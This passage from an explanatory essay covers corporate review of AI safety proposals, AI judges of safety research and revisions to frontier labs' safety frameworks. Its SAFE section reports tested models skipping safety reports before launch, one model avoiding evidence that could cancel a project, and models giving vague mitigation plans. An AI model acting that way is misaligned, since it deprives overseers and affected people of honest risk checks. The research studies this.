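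Companies use similar panels to choose research projects. *Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo and colleagues, 2017) studies such panels, and Lane and colleagues cite it among works that raise the same concern about conservative choices. Because the study is observational, it offers limited evidence about the effects of panel composition and workload. An overworked panel, or one with a narrow range of expertise, may also receive different proposals than other panels do, which alone could explain why it funds different ones.

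### From grant panels to product reviews

Novelty is a poor measure of how ambitious a safety proposal is. Turning on an existing distress detector for every user may involve no new idea, yet it could prevent far more harm than an inventive safeguard that few people use. Product teams often resist a proposal because of its cost or the number of users it affects, and neither experiment varied those. The novelty penalty is most relevant to proposals that resemble research, such as an untested way of monitoring a model.

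The grant reviewers also had to score each proposal as written. They could not limit it to fewer cases, postpone it or make it opt-in, the changes that removed most of the distress safeguard's protective effect in the opening example. The experiments therefore cannot show whether reviewers tend to weaken the proposals they accept. Company reviewers may never see the boldest version of a proposal, because employees engaged in issue selling often tone it down beforehand.

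Grant reviewers don't own a product or face a ship date, and they lose nothing if they wrongly reject or support a proposal. A product manager who accepts a safeguard has to deal with the delay and the complaints about false alarms. This would probably make product managers harder on such safeguards than the grant reviewers were on novel research, although neither experiment tested it.

Reviewers' attention to weaknesses hurts a safeguard when the safeguard is under review, but it should help stop a bad launch when the product is under review. However, NASA repeatedly decided to fly despite O-ring damage, which suggests that relying on this is risky.

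### AI models as judges of safety research

Companies have begun to give review work to AI, as Meta has done with its product risk reviews. An AI reviewer has no career to protect and never gets tired, but it must also be able to tell a good proposal from a bad one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can do this for safety research. They had a model write research proposals and asked ten AI safety researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then asked other models which of two proposals the researchers had preferred.

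The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues put human performance at 77%, based on the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Most scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

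The human figure overstates the experts' performance, because the benchmark includes only pairs on which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues found that before this filtering, and before any discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. For a typical pair of safety proposals, one expert's preference barely predicted another's. A proposal that loses at this stage may therefore have lost only because of which reviewer it was assigned.

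Discussion alone did not help. Agreement across all judgements was 49% afterwards, and it reached 68% only among judgements that the researchers called strongly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the text. The researchers also had only 90 minutes for a first pass through 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the resources allowed for a considered opinion.

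The models made some mistakes that would matter in a company. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions not to focus on this. If an AI reviewer at a company did the same, it would favour a safeguard that fits the brief over one that addresses a larger danger the brief leaves out.

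*Ideation Arena* (2026) gives a somewhat better picture of AI judges, using over 6,000 votes by 105 researchers on research proposals in general. Fourteen models matched the experts' overall preferences 60–73% of the time. They did worst on feasibility, which is much of what a product review has to decide, and only three got above 60% on it. Both benchmarks measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would work.

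### AI models deciding whether to launch

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested four AI models on a different task, making launch decisions, using a benchmark called SAFE. Each model played a professional, such as a clinical director about to deploy an emergency triage assistant. It could deploy at once or first read a safety report. After reading the report, it could halt the launch, proceed, or launch with a partial mitigation. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a halted one earned nothing.

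| Model | Looked at the report | Halted when the finding was serious | Partial mitigations that were vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 100% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| o3 | 48% | 88% | 94% |

After reading a report, the models most often chose to halt. Sonnet halted in 74% of those cases, o3 in 71% and Opus in 53%, while Opus chose partial mitigation in 29% and proceeded in 18%. Opus read nearly every report, including those that turned out to be harmless, so only about half of the findings it saw were serious enough to require a halt. Its lower halting rate therefore doesn't show that it was the least cautious. o3 read the report in 89% of high-severity cases but only 15% of negligible ones, so it mostly saw findings that called for halting. Its more dangerous failure was launching without reading the report in the other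 11% of high-severity cases.

Models looked at the evidence less often when there was a points penalty for looking. In a separate test on 50 scenarios, all four models always looked when there was no penalty. With a 60-point penalty, the rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Tafveez chose some of these scenarios because models had tended to skip the evidence in them, so the rates would probably be higher in a typical set of scenarios.

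Skipping can be the right choice under these rules. Suppose that any problem would make the launch fail. If the probability of a problem is *p* and looking costs *c*, a model that looks pays *c* and avoids an expected loss of 150*p*. Looking is worthwhile when

150*p* > *c*

If looking deducts 60 points, it is worthwhile only when the probability exceeds 40%. The stated probability should therefore matter a lot, but raising it from 10% to 70% made the models look at most 21 percentage points more often. They responded much more to how severe a problem would be. The points also count only the project's own loss, and a reviewer who included harm to patients or customers would look more often.

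The power to cancel a project can discourage people from asking questions, and o3 behaved in a similar way. It looked only 40% of the time when looking was free but any problem found could delay or cancel the project. It looked 86% of the time when it had a duty to fix problems and cancellation wasn't mentioned. Opus and GPT-5.5 always looked in both conditions.

Partial mitigation was the proper response to minor problems, but the models often didn't say what they would do. Tafveez used another model to classify their explanations, and two human checkers agreed with its labels 68% and 81% of the time. A plan counted as genuine if someone could check it, such as a launch to 5% of traffic with an automatic rollback if errors exceeded 2%. In many explanations, the models promised only a quick fix now and a full patch later.

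The models in SAFE had only the colleagues, customers and deadlines described in the prompt, and they may behave differently from managers with a real product to ship. But their decisions to launch depended heavily on whether a partial fix seemed available. For each model, Tafveez took 45 cases in which the model had proceeded or chosen partial mitigation, and rewrote the finding to make it harder to mitigate. All four models then halted in every case.

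## What safety and ethics staff report in interviews and surveys

Since 2019, researchers have been interviewing employees who have argued with product teams over real launches. These employees can describe what happens under pressure to ship a product and satisfy a manager, which reviewers in experiments don't face. Most worked on fairness, transparency or harmful content at large technology companies, and nearly all the interviews took place before 2025.

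Ahlawat and colleagues looked most closely at whether ethics work changes products, in 26 interviews held between February and July 2023. Half the interviewees worked for social media companies and half for companies that mainly sell to other businesses. Eighteen worked at firms with at least 80,000 employees. The interviewees included engineers, researchers and product managers assigned to ethics work, and five did the work as contractors or volunteers.

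The researchers found interviewees through LinkedIn, personal contacts and recommendations from other interviewees. People with frustrating experiences may be more likely to agree to an interview, and several interviewees lost their jobs before or after taking part. Their accounts are good evidence of how a safety proposal can fail, but not of how often this happens.

### Measuring a problem and fixing it

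Interviewees could talk at length about the problems they had identified and the metrics they had built, but many admitted that they knew little about what product teams then decided. They had little say in the fixes, even though they controlled the measurements.

Some interviewees thought product managers should have the authority to decide. The scientist who was told before a major launch that the findings wouldn't matter said of this authority, "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done." A model has to be useful and affordable as well as responsible, and many interviewees felt they lacked the background to weigh these goals against one another.

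Ethics staff could need a product team's help even to measure a system. One interviewee said product teams did not give ethics staff access to a version of the system that matched what customers would use, so the staff had to write their own scripts to collect its output.

Even after staff had measured a harm, they found it hard to persuade product teams to address it. Product teams have revenue and market share forecasts for a new feature, but a harm that hasn't happened yet is difficult to price. One interviewee said that a warning about harm is not the same as saying "this can contribute 20% to our main goal metric". If a mitigation works, the harm doesn't occur, so the ethics team has little to show for its effort when budgets are next discussed.

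Even so, ethics staff sometimes won a compromise. In the scientist's dispute over a generative AI product, the disputed function stayed but other parts got stricter limits. Those limits prevented little if most of the misuse that the ethics staff feared would have come through the disputed function. It is unclear from the scientist's account whether it would have, and the product team may have had good reasons to think the fears were exaggerated.

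Deadlines pushed fixes into later releases and could also narrow a proposal before any reviewer saw it. One interviewee had noticed that product teams usually thought about ethics at the end of development, and so concentrated on mitigations that engineers could add at that point. More thorough remedies, such as collecting new training data, got less attention.

The quick fixes that product teams preferred typically hid a harmful output without removing its cause. Some created new problems. One interviewee worried that blocking or altering outputs for containing certain identity terms can erase the people those terms describe. Ethics staff also had to redo some fixes that product teams had designed without them.

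Interviewees at different companies recalled that people inside their companies already knew about some of the problems that dominated the news after generative AI systems were released. But not everyone thought the launches were wrong. Some staff wanted to see how people would use a new technology before adding restrictions. One agreed with their employer's decision to market a product as very experimental, since customers would then expect mistakes.

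### Three arguments that move product teams

Ethics staff who couldn't order a fix looked for reasons that product teams already accepted. Ahlawat and colleagues identify three: the law requires the fix, the fix improves the product, or the company is in a public crisis.

The legal argument worked best. Existing or expected laws had led some companies to set up whole teams to document their models or make advert delivery fairer. One interviewee, however, had worked on transparency and on explaining models' decisions until the team switched to compliance. The interviewee said the team was now doing the right thing for the company, but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

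Appealing to product quality works when the same flaw harms people and puts off customers. Businesses don't want a language model that invents facts or insults their clients, so a team can fix these problems without settling any ethical dispute. One product manager gave the hypothetical example of racial bias in creators' earnings on a platform, which would damage trust in the platform and so slow its growth.

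The quality argument works badly for harms or benefits that involve few users. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because such a "little sliver of content" would not help the product team reach its main goals. Sometimes the quality argument supports the harmful choice. Product leaders and executives at one company wanted to cut all kinds of civic and political content to keep users entertained, and staff had to point out that some of it was socially valuable.

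Ethics staff briefly gain unusual power during crises such as elections, public unrest or scandals. In these periods, they could be "more heavy-handed" in changing a model, and product teams cooperated. The effects can last, as when one engineer's tool for distinguishing types of sensitive content in high-risk periods led to a broader project on such content. But opportunities to make such changes often arise only after people have been hurt.

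Some employees therefore ask colleagues to imagine a crisis before it happens. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* that practitioners raised questions in meetings such as "What if ProPublica [an investigative news organisation] found out about ...?" This may prevent newsworthy harms. If a harm is legal, affects few users and stays out of the news, staff have none of the three arguments for preventing it.

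### Incentives, vetoes and personal risk

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, when many companies had no ethics team. Eleven volunteered their own time, and 14 worked alone. Companies most often judged them by whether their work made money. Those in product teams had to express their results in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers, none of which measures avoided harm. Volunteers also struggled to get credit for the work in performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed.

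The study is also a source for the recommendation that employees be able to veto an AI system. This recommendation came from a workshop at a machine learning conference, not from the interviews. After hearing the study's early findings, 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted individual employees, oversight committees, investors and board members each to be able to stop a system without being overruled. NASA's experience supports making such vetoes final, since the manager who barred shuttle flights over the damaged booster joint then waived the bar six times.

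A veto would give ethics staff the power over mitigation that Ahlawat's interviewees lacked, but it would also increase false alarms. If ten people could each stop a launch, and each wrongly objected to 5% of harmless products independently of the others, together they would stop 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the harmless products. A company could reduce this by giving the veto to fewer people or requiring two to agree, but it would then miss some of the dangers that only one person notices. The workshop's participants were a self-selected group interested in responsible AI, and they didn't test the idea.

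Without a veto, employees who object to a launch have to rely on persuasion, and objecting can hurt their careers. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on responsible AI. One interviewee, whom they call Sam, said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it", because the development process had no place for such objections. Promotions depended on launches and product metrics, so a colleague who helped her delay a product might hurt their own chances of promotion too.

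Another interviewee, Dave, had started his previous company's AI ethics work. He left after realising that if a serious problem surfaced near a launch, he would be the one to find it and might have to become a whistleblower, with "really no protections in place for me". Several participants said that people from marginalised backgrounds bore more of this pressure. Ayesha, a woman of colour, often felt that she had to speak up when she saw something terrible happening, and then had to respond diplomatically to colleagues' hostility.

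Frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder still. One intern had three bosses in three months, and staff who had spent time winning a product team's trust could find that the team no longer existed.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. The sample may therefore leave out the people with the most to fear, in which case the study understates the risk. It may equally leave out people who were content and saw no reason to talk.

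### Where formal reviews helped

Some employees came to rely less on persuasion by adding their questions to a review that was already mandatory. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim et al., 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. One was a data scientist whose company had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist. The company's privacy team already had a ten-question assessment that every product team had to complete before launching an AI feature, and the data scientist and a teammate got fairness questions added to it. They no longer had to persuade anyone to fill in a form, and people from other teams began offering to help.

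The data scientist doubted that the arrangement could last without more resources. A completed form shows only that somebody answered the questions, and Waldman found in his research on privacy that staff can come to treat the paperwork itself as the protection. The tactic also needs a strong privacy process to build on, and everyone who described it to Deng, Yildirim and colleagues worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees.

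Some companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had full release reviews, which included an ethics review alongside privacy, security and accessibility reviews. Because product teams expected the ethics review, they had to think about possible harms beforehand. They submitted risk assessments, test results and comparisons with benchmarks. Senior leaders appeared to read these documents closely, and questioned data that looked cherry-picked. Ethics staff then worked with the product team on new requirements. Product teams had to make essential changes before release, while slower fixes got a lower priority.

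These reviews were usually optional at first. One interviewee remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part, until leaders made the process compulsory. The gradual start gave product teams time to get used to the process and ethics staff time to improve it.

These leaders asked for more information, whereas Meyer and Rowan would expect managers to avoid close inspection. This is evidence against the view that such procedures exist only for show. But even at companies with such reviews, the product side still made the final decisions.

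A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve the product. Most who had experience of this process liked it, partly because it caught problems that colleagues without ethics training would have missed. Early review also avoids much of the conflict over deadlines, since a design is easier to change than a finished product.

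None of these studies measured whether formal reviews reduced harm to users. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies with a bias metric in their A/B tests start by counting how often an update exceeds the acceptable level of bias and gets approved anyway. That would show whether the metric ever stops an update. Researchers would still have to track what happened to users to learn whether anyone was better off.

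### What product managers say about their own power

Ethics staff can say that a product team rejected their advice, but they may not know why. Ali and colleagues also heard from a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that the company was well managed and that ethical problems "rarely surface", although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. The researchers then wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

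In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) examined product managers' views more systematically. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, four-fifths of them in the technology industry, and ran an online survey of 303 people who worked in product management in several countries. Google funded the research.

The survey is less informative about AI launches than its size suggests. Only about half the respondents were product managers, and others worked in roles such as marketing or design. Respondents came from many industries, including manufacturing and retail. People qualified for the survey if they used generative AI in their everyday work, even if they had never helped build an AI product. They could select as many of the following practices as applied.

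| Practice respondents said they had adopted | Share |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about a model's data or limitations | 38.3% |
| Documenting models or data, or similar transparency work | 30.7% |
| Using methods that help explain a model's output | 30.4% |
| Testing for unfairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
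| Adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave | 14.2% |
| None of these | 19.8% |

Individuals can protect privacy, the most common practice, without a budget or a manager's approval, but audits and adversarial testing need specialists, time and management support. Clear incentives at work were associated with audits and adversarial testing, but not significantly associated with privacy protection or transparency. About 77% of respondents said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" means made it harder for them or their team to use generative AI responsibly.

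Smith and colleagues found an odds ratio of 14.44 for adversarial testing at companies with a generative AI policy. They report this as company support making some practices "up to fourteen times more likely", which overstates the result. Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who don't. If 3% of people at companies without a policy did such testing, this odds ratio would imply about 31% at companies with one, or ten times as many. The estimate is also imprecise, because only about 43 respondents reported any adversarial testing. It doesn't show that a policy causes testing, since a company that takes safety seriously may well introduce both.

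In the interviews, product managers saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders and rejected the idea that they were the gatekeepers of ethical decisions. One assumed that someone must already have checked a product because so many teams had to approve it before it reached the market. Another said that promotions depended on shipping products, so an objection without a suggested way forward was a disaster for everyone.

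Engineers and ethics specialists tend to think that product managers decide, while product managers think that their superiors or a specialist team do. If each group is right that it doesn't decide, a product can launch without anyone consciously accepting the residual risk. But product managers have a motive to play down their influence when a researcher asks about ethics. Both accounts may be partly true, with executives setting the goals and product managers deciding each week which work can wait.

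### Whether the findings still hold

Ethics work in industry has become more formal since most of these interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the older studies, employees often found bias by accident or tested for it on their own initiative. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, in-house procedures for fairness testing, and staff whose performance targets include documentation. Some companies now have oversight boards and require AI tools to meet risk thresholds before deployment. Volunteers like those Rakova's team met in 2019 are probably less typical today.

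Priorities seem to have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. This total covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the problem is getting better or worse. Controlled experiments are rare throughout the literature; only two papers ran them, while 106 used interviews. Generative AI has made measurement harder, because practitioners struggle to define a fair output when a model can produce almost anything and it is unclear whom the output might affect.

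*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) suggests that better procedures don't guarantee cooperation. The study set out to improve the templates, checklists and audits that one technology organisation used for responsible AI (RAI). The researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed two advocates from the governance team and three data scientists. They found that the bigger problem was that staff resisted the process or saw no connection between it and their work. The study covered only one organisation, although the researchers had heard similar complaints from colleagues elsewhere.

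None of these interview studies focused on safety staff at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, who may be in a different position. Executives have publicly acknowledged the danger that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Staff who test for it may be able to point to a written promise to act on the results, which could give them some of the authority that ethics teams lacked. But they also work under intense pressure to release new models quickly, and acting on a test result that would delay a flagship model costs the company much more than fixing a fairness problem in a minor feature.

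## What published safety frameworks promise and how the promises change

A written promise helps safety staff only if it requires someone to act on a bad test result and is still in force when that result arrives. Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by 2025, most of them after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Seven have since revised theirs.

### Who can stop a launch at OpenAI

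OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biology, for example, if it gives a novice enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide, to create a known biological threat. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and to have them during development as well for a Critical model.

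Before a release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can also ask for slower studies, such as laboratory work or attacks on the model by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

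OpenAI's advisory group can't stop a launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision and accepts any residual risk. The same person appoints the group's members, to one-year terms, and its chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing severe risks.

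The board of directors is above the chief executive and can reverse decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the board doesn't have to approve a launch beforehand, so it may act only after the model is out. A reversal could still work for a chatbot on OpenAI's own servers, but it would be too late for a model that people had already downloaded.

At OpenAI, one person accepts the risk. This is clearer than what product managers and ethics staff described in the interview studies, where each side thought the other decided. The advisers' independence is weak because they owe their seats to the person they advise. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisers' recommendation, which makes it harder to overrule the advisers without employees noticing. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major launches, but not the advisers'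 recommendation.

### What other companies specify

The table sets OpenAI's rules beside those of three other companies, using passages that Zhu extracted from their frameworks.

| Framework | Who decides | What triggers a review or stricter rules | What the company requires before a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advisory group's recommendation; the board can reverse | A new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold existing safeguards don't cover | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
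| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Under version 2.0, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | An "appropriate governance function", where version 2.0 had named three councils | A critical capability level, such as a model that has substantially accelerated AI development | A judgement that may consider how much risk the model adds to that from competitors' models |
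| Meta, version 2 | The clause on high-risk models names no decision-maker | Tests that suggest a high risk before any mitigation | Strong evidence that mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower, even under attack |

Such vagueness about who decides is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For most companies, the researchers could not tell who made the final decision or had a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, while Anthropic scored 75%.

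Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to the novelty of AI. The gap between these combined best practices and the median company was widest on governance, at 75% to 20%, which is also the area where older industries offer the most to copy. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

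A company scores points for making a commitment, even if the commitment is poor or the company doesn't keep it. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic replaced the policy behind its 34% score about two months after the study appeared.

### When a review has to happen

A company can follow its review procedure and still release a dangerous update if its framework doesn't require a review of that update. This was the issue in a dispute over Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer reasoning before it answers. People disagreed over whether the update needed a new safety evaluation.

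An update that gives a model more time to reason can count as a new setting for a model that staff have already tested, or as a more capable system. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and the threshold for concern is 50%. With more time to reason, the same model scores 55%. A rule that requires tests only for new models would not require a retest, even though the earlier finding no longer holds.

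OpenAI's rule would probably catch it, because the rule covers updated releases as well as new models, including significant new features and small updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. OpenAI also promises to test models at their most capable settings and treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. But the rule is partly circular, because staff often have to test an update to learn whether it has gained enough ability to need testing. A footnote makes this worse. Models that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. The Safety Advisory Group rules on unclear cases.

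According to Zhu, version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework called for a full assessment once a model did notably better on tests in risky areas, defined as a gain equivalent to four times as much effective computing power. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements also triggered an assessment, a rule that could have covered an update like Deep Think. Version 3.0 relies on the regular Risk Reports instead. A fixed schedule leaves less to argue about, but a risky update could be in use for months before the next report.

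Companies can also change which models their rules cover. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file containing its framework without changing the version number. The old text applied to models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available, while the new text applied only to models that exceeded them.

### How often commitments change

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks he could retrieve and compared twelve pairs of successive versions. He identified 710 commitments, meaning statements in which a company binds itself to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". He checked whether each commitment in the older version survived, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. He counted a change as material if it altered how the commitment binds the company, for instance by turning "will" into "may", raising a threshold or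 dropping an outside reviewer.

Companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The 75% is a share of the changes, not of all commitments. The older versions contained roughly 540 commitments, and about 230 of them survived without a material change.

The 75% figure also leaves out additions. Zhu found 173 commitments with no counterpart in the earlier version, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. Neither percentage weights changes by importance, and one deleted promise to pause training may matter more than ten new promises to write reports.

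Zhu then asked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn of each change. He calls a change announced if the account identifies it and its direction, partially announced if the account mentions only the general subject, and silent if it mentions neither. This gives two versions of what he calls the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

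lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30% (118 of 392). These figures include additions, so a new promise that a company did not announce counts as silent. Excluding additions would raise the strict rate only to 66%.

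xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them. Zhu left these out of the rates, which makes the industry look better. Counting xAI's 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Some partially announced changes show why the strict rate is useful. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, it mentioned "adjusting" the schedule without saying in which direction. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. One of the old definitions described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" and included models that *could* be used for such acceleration. The new one refers only to "historical rates" and covers only models that already *have* been used this way. Meta,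 by contrast, stated openly that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models.

By the strict standard, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies therefore mentioned the subject of a weakened promise about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to say which way it had changed. Zhu sees the gap as a sign of decoupling, because Vaughan's structural secrecy would explain incomplete changelogs but not why they identify strengthenings more often than weakenings. He doesn't infer that anyone meant to mislead.

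Language models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only human coder. A system based on Anthropic's Claude made the first pass. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually, had the system repeat the work three times, and re-examined the 249 rows where any repeat differed from his coding. He then had two other Claude models code a sample, and their results largely matched his on whether and how a commitment had changed. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

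The lenient rate is the least reliable result. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The models that did the coding all came from Anthropic, whose own policy was among those coded. Zhu has released the texts and codes, so others can check his decisions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It loosened this promise in stages. According to Zhu, the company replaced it in version 2.0 of its safety framework, in October 2024, with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and did not mention the change in its account of the revision.

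Some firm limits remained. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If a new model in training matched or exceeded one that needed a higher level of security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. It also promised to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) in some circumstances.

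Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed these unilateral commitments. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds a safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports and rules for external review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this structure.

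Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It wanted to make unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment" and leave the larger risks for companies to address together. A serious argument for this approach is that if one company stops while its competitors continue, the competitors will still build dangerous models, and the company that stopped will have less influence over how they do it. A promise that executives expect to break may also be worse than none, because regulators and staff could rely on it.

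This clause doesn't require a pause in a close race, which is when a pause matters most. If two companies are level and both have the same clause, neither has a clear lead and both continue, even if each would have stopped had the other done so. Before version 3.0 appeared, Stelling and colleagues had warned that the whole industry could lower its standards over time because several companies already judged their own risk relative to their competitors'.

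Anthropic explained the main change publicly and at length, but the revision contained 86 material changes. Zhu found that Anthropic's account did not identify 58 of them by the strict standard and 27 by the lenient one. One of the 27 ended a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, but not for this one, which was its largest.

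### OpenAI's rivals and the end of the persuasion category

OpenAI added its own clause about competitors in 2025. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company.

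The clause makes sense if attackers can switch to the competitor's model, because blocking 95% of their attempts on ChatGPT would then prevent little harm. But some attackers won't know about the other model, won't have access to it or will find it less capable, and OpenAI's safeguard still matters against them. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is also a weak limit, since OpenAI could go down to blocking 25% of attempts if the competitor blocks 20%. The main remaining limit is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

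OpenAI disclosed this clause in its changelog, along with its decision to stop tracking persuasion. The previous framework had a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. Under version 2, OpenAI tracks only risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to handle them through usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning with its products, and through investigations of misuse.

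The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". In his view, the need for a societal response doesn't excuse OpenAI from acting too. The difference matters in practice because a tracked category requires tests before each covered launch and safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, whereas investigators look for misuse after people have the product.

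Other parts of version 2 were improvements. OpenAI dropped the "flawed approach" of checking safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the safeguarded model, and promised to assess how well each safeguard works. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version's more sensible structure and its attention to the internal use of misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertises stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but the LessWrong post argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

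OpenAI left two other changes out of its twelve-point changelog. One was a footnote exempting many fine-tuned and compressed models. The other replaced a promise to continue giving outside researchers and governments access for testing with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion.

### What the law adds

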